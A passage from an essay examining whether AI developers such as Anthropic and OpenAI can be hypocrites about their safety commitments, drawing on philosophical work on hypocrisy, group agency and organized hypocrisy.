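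The penalty is the hardest part to arrange, because a company that sets its own can usually waive it. The most natural penalty is to delay the next training run or release until the company meets the milestone. Anthropic's pretraining delay comes close, but Anthropic itself decides when it has made enough progress to end the delay.

Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026, Google released an updated mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when her group asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the existing ones applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. Google may well have done enough testing, but only Google decided whether its rule applied.

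The drawback of strict tests is that if companies are heavily penalized for every missed milestone, they will choose easy ones or, like Desai's police agencies, avoid formal commitments. Christensen and colleagues suggest that critics tolerate a gap for a while, provided the company documents the steps it takes, including those that fail. This bargain suits goals that depend on research, such as finding a reliable way to align a very capable model, because nobody can promise a discovery by a certain date. It suits a promise to provide computing power or to wait 14 days less well, because a company can keep such promises whenever it decides to and so has much less excuse for breaking them.

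## Whether a corporation can be a hypocrite in the moral sense

A developer that breaks a promise it could easily have kept has done something wrong, but it is a hypocrite in the moral sense only if it was insincere or did not take the promise seriously. Philosophers worked out what this involves by thinking about individual people, who either mean what they say or don't. It is less obvious how a company could mean what it says when its thousands of employees believe different things.

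### What makes a person a hypocrite

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes two traditions of thought about hypocrisy. In one, hypocrites try to mislead or manipulate others by advocating principles they are not really committed to. In the other, their fault is making exceptions for themselves, whether or not they pretend anything.

*On Hypocrisy* (Kittay, 1982) starts with a puzzle about pretence. A sexist employer wants to impress a woman with his open-mindedness, so he hires a well-qualified woman for a job that men usually do and treats her with respect. He seems to behave better than an openly sexist employer who would turn her away, yet people tend to condemn him both for his sexism and for hiding it.

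Kittay defines a hypocrite as someone who pretends to be better than she is, by some accepted norm, in a part of life where sincerity matters. An actor on stage isn't a hypocrite, because the audience knows she is playing a role. A donor who hides her generosity to avoid thanks isn't one either, because she pretends to be worse than she is. A con man who fakes his faith in a product also doesn't qualify, because his victims ultimately care whether the product works, not whether he believed in it.

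According to Kittay, sincerity matters in friendship, religion and virtue because in these areas we treat what people do as a sign of what they feel and intend. She imagines a German, Schultz, who hates Jews but craves the approval of people who condemn anti-Semitism. So he protects his Jewish friend Franck from the Nazis, and dies in a concentration camp. Years later Franck finds Schultz's diary and learns his motives. Kittay thinks Schultz injured Franck even while saving his life, because Franck wrongly believed that his friend respected him.

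A company could also be a perfect hypocrite if it followed every safety rule it announced without caring about safety. The public would have less to complain about than Franck, since few people need a company's esteem. But Schultz's good conduct depended on whose approval he wanted, and a company that behaves well only for its reputation may likewise stop when it needs to please someone else.

Kittay doubts that sincerity really matters in politics, because politics mixes ideals with pragmatism and crude self-interest. The same doubt applies to much of what companies say. Nobody minds if the person who writes an advertisement for a chatbot prefers another one. Safety promises seem different, because outsiders can rarely check them and have to rely partly on the developer meaning what it says. The developer's sincerity would matter less if there were binding rules and good inspectors.

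Crisp and Cowton thought that earlier discussions of hypocrisy had gone wrong by failing to recognize its distinct forms. *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness* (1994) describes four, which the invented cases in the table illustrate.

| Kind | A person | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretence | Feigns piety to win a rich man's trust | Publishes a safety framework that its leaders never intend to follow |
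| Blame | Condemns a colleague for padding his expenses, and pads her own | Condemns a rival for releasing a model before its tests are finished, and does the same |
| Inconsistency | Urges everyone to give to charity, and gives nothing | Urges every developer to wait 60 days before a release, and waits ten |
| Complacency | Takes pride in never lying, and never wonders how his workers live | Reports small faults promptly, and never asks whether its tests would catch a dangerous model |

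Crisp and Cowton argue that hypocrites share a failure to take morality seriously. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, raise several objections. An avowed egoist doesn't take morality seriously, but he isn't a hypocrite, because he never claimed to. A fanatic who can't live up to his own impossible standards may take morality too seriously. And a father who secretly smokes while warning his children against it may be acting out of concern for them.

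The egoist is not a problem if we add that a hypocrite must profess the norm. Crisp and Cowton deal with the father by applying their account only to hypocrites, not to hypocritical acts. The fanatic is harder to dismiss. Lynch and Fisher (2012), in *Pure Hypocrisy*, also argue that some hypocrites are serious and sincere "all the way down". If so, insincerity and a lack of seriousness are not necessary for being a hypocrite, though they may still be sufficient.

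### Lies, lapses and changes of mind

A man who says he locked the office when he didn't is a liar, but that alone doesn't make him a hypocrite, because a hypocrite in Kittay's sense misrepresents himself. A hypocrite can also deceive people without saying anything false, as the sexist employer could just by being polite.

Weakness of will also differs from hypocrisy. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* describes a preacher who sincerely condemns gay sex and then has it once. Overcome with guilt, he tells the public, resigns and stops condemning others. He acted against his own judgment, but he isn't a hypocrite. In another version, he keeps doing it, feels guilty each time, avoids thinking about it further, and continues to blame other people. This makes him a hypocrite, because he expects others to take responsibility for what they do but doesn't do so himself.

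The same paper describes a geologist who says it would be deeply immoral to work for an oil company. A friend tells her that the starting salary is $500,000. A few weeks later she takes such a job and says the science turned out to be less clear than she thought. She has just changed her mind if the salary prompted her to study the question honestly, but she is a hypocrite if it distorted her reading of the evidence and she tells herself that it didn't.

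Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause raises the same question. The company received billions of dollars in investment that month, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't settle the matter, because people can profit from a conclusion they reached honestly. It would help to know whether Anthropic's leaders looked as hard for reasons to keep the pledge as for reasons to drop it.

People can be inconsistent without a bad motive. A manager who forgets about one meeting and promises to attend another at the same hour will break one of her promises, but she isn't a hypocrite, because she isn't trying to look virtuous. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people see hypocrisy when they interpret a mismatch between words and deeds as a claim to a moral benefit that the speaker hasn't earned.

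Ordinary people use the word "hypocrite" more freely than most philosophers do. Alicke, Gordon and Rose, in *Hypocrisy*, asked 959 psychology students to judge short stories. About 57% called a father a hypocrite for telling his son to avoid drugs while openly admitting his own past use, and 69% did when he lied about his past. Only 12% said the same of an anti-drug campaigner with a severe back injury who took painkillers once, but 83% said it of a priest who preached against adultery and committed it once after months of resistance.

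These are the views of students at one American university. But if other people share them, a company can expect to be called a hypocrite even when it admits that its conduct does not match its words. That admission should matter more to someone judging whether the company deserves blame, since it removes the pretence.

### The argument in four premises

The case for corporate hypocrisy can be put as follows.

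1. An agent is a hypocrite if it professes a norm and fails to follow it, and does so insincerely or without taking the norm seriously.
2. The profession and the failure must belong to the same agent.
3. A corporation with procedures for forming and revising its views is one agent.
4. Some AI developers are corporations of this kind.

It follows that some AI developers can be hypocrites, though not that any of them is. Premise 1 leaves out perfect hypocrites like Schultz, but critics of AI companies usually complain about conduct that falls short of the companies' stated standards. Premise 2 seems hard to deny, since a woman who condemns smoking does not become a hypocrite when her brother lights a cigarette.

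Premise 4 is also fairly safe to accept if premise 3 is true. Anthropic has a board, a written policy on dangerous capabilities, and a process for amending that policy, which it used in February 2026. Most of the dispute is about premise 3.

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who holds which post and rules for recognizing when a decision is the company's own. Suppose three executives vote on whether an oil company should join a cartel. Each may have private reasons, but if they follow the procedure and their decision fits established policy, French thinks we can also truly say that the company acted for its own reasons.

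*Corporate Sincerity* uses a similar test, drawn from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Under this test, a corporate agent is a group organized by rules that set up procedures or offices for revising its own rules. A company with a process for amending its safety framework has such rules, unlike a crowd.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that to count as an agent, a group must form beliefs and aims, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. To be fit for blame, it must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. They think some companies meet these conditions. Their main argument is that a group can't always adopt the majority view of its members and stay consistent.

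### A board whose votes conflict

Suppose an AI developer's three-member board votes on whether the company's new model poses a serious risk, whether a serious risk requires a pause, and whether to pause. The members all agree that there is no other reason to pause.

| | Is the model a serious risk? | Does a serious risk require a pause? | Should we pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
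| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben thinks the company can manage a serious risk by watching the model closely, and Cleo thinks this model is safe enough. Ada, Ben and Cleo are each consistent, but the board has resolved that the model is a serious risk, that a serious risk requires a pause, and that it will not pause.

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent results on linked questions like these if it must also meet three conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of views, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

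The board could vote only on the first two questions and let the answers decide the third. It would then pause, although two of its three members oppose a pause. Or it could vote only on the pause and adopt no official reasons. It would then carry on, but would have no reasons to give the public. In the first case, the company's view on pausing differs from that of most of its directors, which is why List and Pettit say that a group can have a mind of its own.

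When the votes come in, the board is incoherent but not hypocritical, because nobody has pretended anything and nobody may have noticed the conflict. A group that never notices such conflicts, or can't do anything about them, barely qualifies as an agent in List and Pettit's sense. The test is therefore how the board responds once someone points out the conflict.

It then has three honest options. It can pause. It can look again at the evidence and conclude that the risk is not serious. Or it can accept Ben's view and change the rule, so that a serious risk requires either a pause or close monitoring. If it has published the old rule, it should publish the new one too. List and Pettit describe a procedure in which members' first votes are provisional, and a chair reports any conflict and asks them to reconsider.

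Suppose the board does none of this. It publishes the first two resolutions because they reassure regulators and follows the third because investors like it. The company then professes a norm, knows that it applies, and does nothing to put it into effect. This looks like hypocrisy, at least in the sense of not taking the norm seriously.

Ada need not be a hypocrite, since she voted for a pause and lost. Ben and Cleo also voted honestly, but they share the blame if they block every attempt to correct the record. So the company can be guilty of hypocrisy even if at least one of its directors is not.

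### Whether there is anyone to blame

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers disagree about whether groups such as corporations can themselves be morally responsible, or only their members can. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has long denied that corporations can. In 1983 he argued that people are morally responsible for an act when they carry out their own intention by moving their own bodies. A corporation has no body apart from its members' bodies. When a corporation releases a model, Velasquez would hold responsible the people who decided on the release and the people who carried it out.

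*Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) argues that corporations have intentions only in a figurative sense. It also warns that when a company is blamed, guilty managers can hide behind it while innocent employees and shareholders suffer when it is punished.

The voting paradox doesn't refute Velasquez. If the premises a board has adopted require a pause that most directors did not want, he could still trace the pause to the directors' acceptance of the procedure. The paradox shows that a company's official view can differ from its members' views, but not that the company is the right thing to blame for acting on that view.

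Promises are a better reason to treat the company as an agent. The two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment project left within a year of the company promising the project computing power. If only individuals can make promises, it is unclear what obligation their successors had, since many had promised nothing. Most people would say that OpenAI still owed the computing power. Velasquez could reply that a company can have legal and financial obligations without deserving moral blame. But the promise was not obviously a contract, and people thought OpenAI should keep it anyway.

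A related objection is that blame makes no sense for something that cannot feel. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, writes that even God could not send the International Monetary Fund to hell, or make sense of its deserving to suffer as a collective. This seems right about suffering, since a fine hurts a company only in the sense that its shareholders lose money. But deserving criticism is different from deserving to suffer, and the charge of hypocrisy is a criticism.

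In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess accept for the sake of argument that a full moral agent must be capable of attitudes such as guilt and indignation, and argue that corporations can have states that serve the same functions. A person who feels guilt notices that she did wrong, admits it, makes amends and tries not to do it again. A company can have settled procedures that lead it to do all of this. Rich (2016) goes further, arguing in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* that corporations are emotional entities.

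Calling a company a hypocrite doesn't require accepting that companies have emotions. Complacency, the fourth kind of hypocrisy in Crisp and Cowton's list, is mostly about what someone attends to, and a company can attend to a norm or neglect it. A company that takes a safety norm seriously gives someone the job of applying it, funds the work, investigates when the norm fails, and sometimes gives something up to follow it. This is why it matters that OpenAI refused requests for more chips, whatever anyone there felt about refusing. Velasquez may think this is seriousness only in a figurative sense, but critics can still use it to tell good companies from bad ones.

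People tend to judge organizations as they judge individuals. Effron and colleagues cite a study of firms that had backdated stock options, which means pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Share prices fell further at firms that had previously advertised initiatives on good corporate governance than at firms that had advertised other initiatives. Investors seem to have punished the mismatch, though they may just have concluded that those firms' other claims were unreliable too. Their reaction shows that it is natural to accuse a corporation of hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the accusation is correct.

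*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that treating companies as moral agents is a mistake and the reason corporate social responsibility achieves so little. It suggests pursuing the same aims through politics. This is a useful warning to people who work to expose an AI company's hypocrisy but not to change the law. But Amodei's critics have often done both, and a developer's record of broken promises is a decent argument for a law.

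### Hypocrisy as lost standing

Isserow and Klein offer a way to avoid the dispute about corporate minds. They think a hypocrite is someone who has undermined his claim to *moral authority*, the standing to guide and criticize other people's conduct, through a mismatch between his judgments and his actions. People gain this standing when they moralize because others assume they live by what they say, and a hypocrite has enjoyed the resulting esteem without living that way.

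This account applies to groups whether or not they have attitudes. On this view, calling the United States hypocritical about foreign policy mainly means that nobody should take its lofty pronouncements seriously. Similarly, someone could say that a developer that releases untested models has no standing to lecture its rivals about testing, and Velasquez could agree.

The account also explains why humility helps. Isserow and Klein note that a speaker who first admits she is in no position to criticize claims less authority, and so has less of it to lose. When Amodei conceded a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, he weakened his claim to be an example for the industry but made it harder to accuse him of hypocrisy.

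Isserow and Klein's account supports the claim that a company can be a hypocrite, but it doesn't establish how much blame the company deserves. An organization could lose its standing through a mismatch between its words and actions that was nobody's fault, and it would then be odd to condemn it harshly. Isserow and Klein accept that hypocrites can have noble motives, and that blame may not be fully appropriate when they do. To judge how much blame a company deserves, we need to know whether it was sincere.

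### How a company can be insincere

When the American retailer Hobby Lobby asked for a religious exemption from paying for some of its employees' contraceptives, people argued about whether the company was sincere. *Corporate Sincerity* uses the case to show that intuitions and a general idea of corporate honesty won't settle the hard cases. One difficulty is that a company speaks through people whose own beliefs may be irrelevant.

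In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey argues that a group lies when it states something it believes to be false, intending to deceive its audience. This means that a company can lie through an honest spokesperson. If the directors know that a model failed its safety tests and give a press officer a statement saying that it passed, the company has lied even if she believes the statement.

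Some philosophers hold that a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as its position. Lackey objects that the directors of a tobacco company might all know that smoking is dangerous but agree, for financial reasons, that the company's official position will be that it is safe. If joint acceptance were belief, the company would believe that smoking is safe and could not be lying when it said so. She therefore ties a group's belief to what enough of its *operative members*, the people whose views direct what it does, actually believe, provided that their grounds for believing it are coherent when taken together.

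The difference matters for the three-member board. Suppose it has agreed to vote only on the first two questions and base the decision about a pause on the results. Ben believes the model is a serious risk but doesn't want a pause, so he votes that the risk is not serious. The majority now holds that there is no serious risk and that a serious risk would require a pause, so the board does not pause.

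One board's record is consistent but misrepresents what two of its three directors believe. The board whose votes conflicted at least reported its members' opinions accurately, so an outsider who checked only for consistency would prefer the wrong board.

Whether the company has lied depends on who knew. If Ben kept his real opinion to himself, he deceived his colleagues as well as the public, and it is hard to say that the company intended to deceive anyone. If Ada found out and they both let the finding go to regulators, the case for calling it a corporate lie is much stronger. The pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic would give a director like Ben a motive, though Karnofsky did not accuse anyone of giving in to it.

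Lackey also discusses groups that talk without caring whether what they say is true. This is closer to what many critics suspect of AI companies. A developer might promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety when nobody there has worked out whether it can, and when it has no plan either to do so or not to. Even if nobody believed the promise was false, the company would not have taken it seriously, and under premise 1 that is enough for hypocrisy if it then breaks the promise.

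So it matters what people at OpenAI knew when Jason Kwon told senators what the company's superalignment promise had always meant. He was speaking for the company, so his own sincerity doesn't settle whether the company was sincere. The best evidence would be what the people who drafted the promise in 2023 understood it to mean.

### An arena or an agent

Brunsson's account makes it harder to accuse a company of hypocrisy, because he explains hypocrisy partly by the independence of the company's parts. When conflict divides an organization enough, he writes, it becomes "more like an arena where other organizations and individuals interact". Disagreement among the people in an arena, such as speakers in a town square, does not make the arena a hypocrite.

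So the better Brunsson's explanation fits a company, the weaker premise 3 becomes. A critic who says that a developer's warnings and releases conflict because no one coordinates them needs more evidence to also say that the company is deceiving us. The moral charge is harder to make against the managers who were "muddling through" in the study by Crilly and colleagues than against those who were "faking it", who at least intended something.

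Companies are rarely arenas on every issue, however. Brunsson's Swedish towns quarreled over taxes but acted as one when they negotiated with industry. An AI developer may likewise be a single agent about its contracts and an arena about legislation. It therefore makes sense to ask, for each norm, whether the company has a procedure connecting the norm to the decision it is supposed to govern.

Anthropic has a procedure for biological weapons, while the Future of Life Institute found none at xAI linking its danger thresholds to releases. A company that writes a serious framework becomes the kind of agent that can betray it, so hypocrisy is harder to prove against xAI on this point, though that hardly makes xAI more admirable.

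At one hypothetical developer, a policy team publishes warnings about untested models, and a product team decides when to release models. Neither team reads the other's work, and nobody is responsible for reconciling the two. At another hypothetical developer, the chief executive writes on Monday that every developer should wait for outside testers to finish, then on Thursday approves the release of a model that outside testers are still testing.

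The second developer is much easier to accuse. The same person professed the norm and set it aside, so premise 2 holds even if Velasquez is right that companies are never to blame. Because she has the authority both to speak for the company and to approve its releases, French would treat the two acts as the company's as well. The first developer may just be a badly run firm with two teams of sincere people.

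Amodei and Sam Altman are closer to the second case, since each publishes warnings about AI and leads a company that releases it. Neither can say he didn't know what the other half of his company was doing. But this only establishes who made the statements and who is responsible for the releases. Either may sincerely want a rule that would bind everyone, but think that following it alone would achieve nothing. To show that they don't take their own warnings seriously, a critic would need to know what happens when a release comes up for approval, such as whether anyone raises these concerns and whether doing so ever changes the decision.

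If fragmentation protects a company from blame, its leaders have a reason to fragment it. De Haan (2022) identifies this kind of problem in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*. A group agent can cause its own moral incapacity, and a morally incapacitated agent is exempt from responsibility. A company could then escape blame by making itself unable to notice that its words and actions conflict.

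We don't excuse people so easily when they cause their own incapacity. A drunk driver is to blame for an accident partly because he was sober when he started drinking. Similarly, a company that closed its team for comparing public commitments with release plans so that it wouldn't hear about conflicts was still an agent when it did so. If the company never had such a team, the blame may belong to the founders who designed it that way, provided they could foresee the result.

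## Whether serving rival constituencies excuses the gap

Even if a company is a single agent and knows that its words and its releases conflict, it can deny that it has done anything wrong. Its leaders may argue that investors, customers, staff, governments and the public want incompatible things, and that the company gives each what it can. This defense has three premises.

1. The company cannot meet all the demands on it through action.
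2. Each demand has some claim on the company.
3. By meeting some demands in talk and others in action, the company gives every group something.

They conclude that it is acceptable for the company to say one thing and do another. If the argument works, it is a justification, meaning the company did nothing wrong. An excuse concedes the wrong but reduces the blame, as when a witness lies in court because someone has threatened her family. A developer that says its rivals force it to race is often asking for an excuse, even if it presents the claim as a justification.

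Roberts, Rodrigue and their co-authors (2015) defend a strong version of the first premise, that contradictory pressures in effect require organizations to be hypocritical. They use the case of two American oil companies during the debate over drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge. But "require" seems too strong. Conflicting demands stop a company from satisfying everyone through action, but the company can still tell one group that its demands won't be met. It may lose support by doing so, but it can choose to accept that loss.

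The second premise doesn't distinguish between having a claim on an organization and having power over it. Brunsson's theory is about power. He writes that an organization can face consistent demands even if people in "groups with no importance to the organization" disagree. The possible victims of a biological weapon mostly don't buy AI models or fund or regulate their developers. A company could satisfy every constituency it depends on and still neglect the people with the most at stake.

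The claims also differ in weight. A Swedish voter who wanted a school and one who wanted a town hall had roughly equal claims on their town. A customer who wants a better model a month sooner has a much weaker claim than a stranger who doesn't want to die in an attack. This difference matters only if waiting the month would make an attack less likely, which developers and their critics often disagree about.

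Numbers make the third premise easier to assess. The invented values below rate how well four policies serve two groups, from 0 to 10.

| What the company does | Investors and customers | People who want restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Releases now and says nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Releases now and calls for caution | 10 | 3 |
| Waits 30 days | 6 | 6 |
| Waits 60 days | 2 | 10 |

Calling for caution is better than saying nothing, since it helps one group without hurting the other. But that does not justify rejecting the 30-day wait. The company would still have to explain why investors and customers should get everything they want while the other group gets mostly words.

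### The benefits of hypocrisy and good faith

Brunsson mostly describes hypocrisy rather than recommending it, but he credits it with benefits. He thinks an organization that is consistent on controversial issues can endanger support that it could secure by being inconsistent. This benefits the organization but does little to justify its conduct to anyone else.

Brunsson also suggests that organizations may benefit society by displaying people's conflicting values, since this may reduce tension within and between individuals and groups, much as legal proceedings do. A one-party state avoids open conflict inside its own structure even though its people disagree, and he suggests that this may be why it needs force to survive. These are good reasons to let people argue inside an organization, but weaker reasons to let the organization say one thing and do another, because a council can debate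 openly and then carry out what it decides.

Meyer and Rowan were judging a narrower practice, in which an organization's members publicly display confidence in its official structure. They write that the resulting good faith "is in no way fraudulent" and may even be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best when the official rules don't suit the work. A teacher who praises the official curriculum at a parents' evening and then works late to adapt it to her class is a fair example.

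Their claim depends on that late work. It would cover an AI developer whose staff publicly support a clumsy safety framework while quietly doing what it was supposed to achieve, but not OpenAI's superalignment promise if, as Fortune's sources said, leaders kept refusing the team's requests for chips. Meyer and Rowan also take no position on whether such organizations are good for society overall. They say that loose coupling makes organizations somewhat less effective, but that commitment to larger purposes may make up for this in the long run.

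### When people take talk for action

People who want restraint may value a company's call for caution mainly because they expect the company to be cautious. Suppose that 2 of their 3 points in the table come from that expectation, and 1 comes from hearing a major developer admit the danger. Once the company releases its model, they are left with 1 point. If they had expected the release, they might have pressed hard enough to get the 30-day wait, which was worth 6 points to them. The call for caution may therefore have left them 5 points worse off.

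A defender of the company can reply that some people value hearing a norm affirmed publicly even when they know that little will follow. Descendants of people wronged by a government often want an apology, though they know it won't undo the wrong. Similarly, when the head of a leading AI company says the danger is real, it helps researchers whose colleagues have accused them of worrying about science fiction, and it gives legislators a statement to quote. Neither benefit depends on a false belief about the company's next release.

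This reply is a good one, and it suggests testing whether the group would still value the statement if it knew exactly what the company was going to do. Amodei's September essay does fairly well, since he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and his warning was useful to people who expected more releases. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power does badly, because it would have been of little use to anyone who knew the company wouldn't provide the chips.

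The reply is harder to combine with compensation, which works by assuring people that someone is dealing with the issue. People who know that nobody is dealing with it have no such reason to relax. They might still press less because the words alone satisfied them, but this is unlikely when they fear a catastrophe, because they want to avoid it. So the more a company's freedom to race depends on compensation, the more likely the company has misled someone.

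### Conflicts of the company's own making

A company has some choice about whom it depends on, unlike the politicians of Runtown, who could not choose their voters. Brunsson writes that some organizations "have to, or choose to" face inconsistent demands, and serving rival constituencies is a much better defense for those that have to.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, started their own company in 2021, and chose to compete at the frontier. The company has since sold shares to the public and taken on spending commitments it can meet only by growing. It chose these competing obligations, like a man who promises the same evening to two friends. He can't defend himself by saying that nobody can be in two places at once. He may be right to keep the more important appointment, but he owes the other friend an apology and should stop making such promises.

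Companies also influence the rules that they later cite as constraints. In an example from Meyer and Rowan, school administrators who invent a new curriculum try to have it accepted as sound educational theory and as meeting government requirements. Anthropic likewise tried to influence the rules with its draft federal bill, as did OpenAI's president with his political donations. A developer that lobbies for a weak rule can't fairly cite the lack of a strong one as its reason for racing.

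Anthropic's defenders can plausibly argue that safety and commerce would have conflicted without it, because OpenAI and Google were already building such models when it began. Its founders may reasonably have thought that a careful company at the frontier would do more good than one that stayed out. They also limited investors' power by keeping control of the votes. If they were right to join the frontier, the rival demands are a drawback of doing something worthwhile.

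But this reply mainly supports the decision to enter the race. It doesn't justify promising more than the company will do once it is there. The reply also gets weaker as the company grows, because the company mostly inherited the race in 2021 but by 2026 is one of the main reasons its rivals have to hurry.

### Talk that delays the law

The demands on developers conflict so sharply partly because no law makes them all slow down together. If a company's reassuring talk delays such a law, the company is prolonging the conflict it cites in its defense. This objection threatens the first premise, because a company that cannot meet a demand alone this year might be able to meet it next year under a binding rule.

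Environmental policy offers a parallel. *Explorations in organized hypocrisy and a proposed direction for a sustainable future* (2023) suggests that corporate hypocrisy is a major barrier to sustainability. But it relies on earlier literature and anecdotal evidence, so it can't establish how much faster companies would have changed without the hypocrisy. The evidence about AI is no better, since nobody knows whether the voluntary White House accord affected Congress.

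A defender can also say that much of the talk is alarming. A chief executive who says his own industry is moving dangerously fast gives legislators a reason to act, and probably does more to advance future legislation than one who says nothing. Anthropic's voluntary framework also gave legislators a model to work from.

This holds for some statements but not others. A company creates pressure for legislation when it says "we cannot control this unless you pass a law," but relieves that pressure when it says "we have agreed on controls." OpenAI did something close to both in September, when it called for mandatory rules and then signed the accord.

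A company could avoid most of this problem by saying, whenever it announces a voluntary measure, what the measure leaves undone and which bill would do it. Amodei did about half of this on 30 November, when he announced a 14-day wait and asked for a law requiring a longer one, but he named no bill.

### What open admission changes

Meyer and Rowan thought an organization would sabotage its own legitimacy if it cynically acknowledged that its structure didn't match its work. Anthropic has come close to testing this. Jared Kaplan blamed competition for the end of the pledge to pause, Amodei conceded that leading the field speeds it up, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safeguards might not keep pace with AI. In effect, Anthropic has said that it is building something it fears and doesn't think it can usefully stop alone. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in a record offering less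 than a month after the prospectus appeared.

This does not clearly refute Meyer and Rowan, because Anthropic never cynically admitted that its safety policy was for show. Pointing to its rivals let it admit the problem and still present itself as acting in good faith. Investors may also have discounted the warnings because every company that sells shares has to list its risks, or they may have taken "dangerous" to mean "powerful".

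Candor removes pretence, at least about whatever the company admits, but the admission has to reach the people who would otherwise be misled. A fund manager who reads 93 pages of risks in a prospectus knows much more than someone who has seen only an advertisement for Claude. The admission also has to be specific, because no one would learn from a general remark about difficult trade-offs that a company had broken a particular promise.

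Hypocrisy can remain even when there is no pretence. The Prindle Institute discusses a case from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, in which a politician campaigns against corruption and is open about his own history of shady deals. Another politician marches with environmental activists although everyone knows about his involvement with oil companies. Neither necessarily deceives anybody, but the first still condemns others, without repentance, for something he has done himself.

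A developer would be in the same position if it admitted releasing models before outside testers had finished but kept criticizing a rival for the same thing. It would be in a better position if it accepted the same criticism and asked for a rule that bound both companies. Amodei's proposed waiting period would bind Anthropic, so he is not obviously making an exception for himself.

Even a candid and fair company can wrong people through what it does. Suppose an engineer builds a dam above a valley, tells the residents that it may burst, and explains that a rival would have built a worse one. He hasn't deceived them, and he would welcome strict rules for all dams. The residents can still object to the dam, because they never agreed to live below it and knowing about the danger doesn't make them safer.

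The same is true of AI. Investors and customers who read a developer's warnings can take their money elsewhere, so candor can largely satisfy the company's duty to be honest with them. People who would suffer in an AI-assisted attack have no such choice. If the developer's presence at the frontier really makes an attack less likely, that lower risk could justify what it does, but the admission adds nothing to the justification.

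Candor can also work as compensation. People tend to trust someone who confesses, and they may press a company less because its chief executive seems worried. An admission would be more useful if outsiders could learn from it what to watch for. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders can hold the company to this only if they know what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

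### A company that promises nothing

A developer could avoid accusations of hypocrisy by no longer talking about safety, since its words would then be consistent with its actions. Some people would consider this an improvement. The MIT Press Reader's *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse* quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that "only the hypocrite is really rotten to the core".

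The same article cites the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that we treat hypocrisy as "the only unforgivable sin" left. Shklar did not endorse this attitude. In *Ordinary Vices* (1984) she ranked cruelty as the worst vice and argued that liberal democracies can't do without some hypocrisy. She thought the accusation was so popular because people who disagree about values find it easier to show that an opponent fails by his own standards than that his standards are wrong.

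This fits the argument about Anthropic well. Someone who thinks Amodei should stop building AI and someone who thinks he exaggerates its dangers can both call him a hypocrite. Neither has to defend a view on the harder and more important question of how dangerous AI is.

Ruth Grant, another political theorist, reached a similar conclusion in *Hypocrisy and Integrity* (1997), a study of Machiavelli and Rousseau. She argues that people in politics depend on the voluntary cooperation of others whose interests conflict with theirs. Some hypocrisy is unavoidable because they can't always get that cooperation by being frank, so the useful task is to work out which kinds are acceptable. Her argument is the best support for the defense from rival demands, because an AI developer also needs cooperation from people who want different things.

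If one developer promises to wait 90 days before a release, another promises nothing, and both wait 30 days, the public is equally safe in both cases. But the first developer has misled people who relied on its promise, such as an engineer who turned down another job because of it. On the other hand, its staff and critics can quote the promise when they ask for a longer wait, whereas critics of the silent developer first have to argue that waiting matters.

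Christensen and colleagues recognize this advantage when they write that playing "the hypocrisy card" can help people resist the powerful. Shklar is right that people use the charge of hypocrisy too readily, but outsiders have few other ways to influence a company where they have no vote. A hypocritical developer is better than a silent one only if its promise gives critics more leverage than it takes away by reassuring everyone else.

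A third developer could promise 30 days, wait 30 days, and say that it would support a law requiring 90. It would keep the higher standard in public view without claiming to meet it. Shklar and Grant give reason to tolerate hypocrisy when honesty would make cooperation impossible, but this developer could probably keep its investors and customers while being honest. Even if rival demands explain why a company waits only 30 days, they don't explain why it has to promise 90, which is a serious problem for the defense.

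### Who answers for the gap

If a gap is wrong, somebody should answer for it. According to the publisher's description of Brunsson's *The Consequences of Decision-Making* (2007), decisions allocate responsibility, among other effects besides choosing between options. His earlier article describes how this works in local government, where outsiders expect politicians to accept responsibility for what administrators do and to explain it to the public. In what Brunsson calls legitimation, the administrators have already chosen the action, so the person who publicly takes responsibility isn't always the one who chose it.

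The chief executive of an AI developer usually bears the most blame for the gap, because he can change both the company's statements and its release dates. Investors' demands don't excuse a broken promise if he knew about them when he made it. An executive who inherited the promise has a better excuse, but only until he has had time to keep it or withdraw it.

Directors are responsible for different things, such as whether anyone checks the company's promises against its releases and what happens to an executive who ignores the result. They depend on executives for much of their information, which is a fair excuse if they asked the right questions and received false answers. They may also have less power than the company's rules suggest, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman.

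Owners vary even more in how responsible they are. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes, so they are nearly as responsible as its executives. Public shareholders can't outvote them, and it would be unfair to blame a small investor for failing to stop a release. But those who bought shares after reading the warnings agreed to profit from the risk, and a large fund can ask for restraint or refuse to buy more shares. Someone whose pension fund automatically buys every large company is much less responsible.

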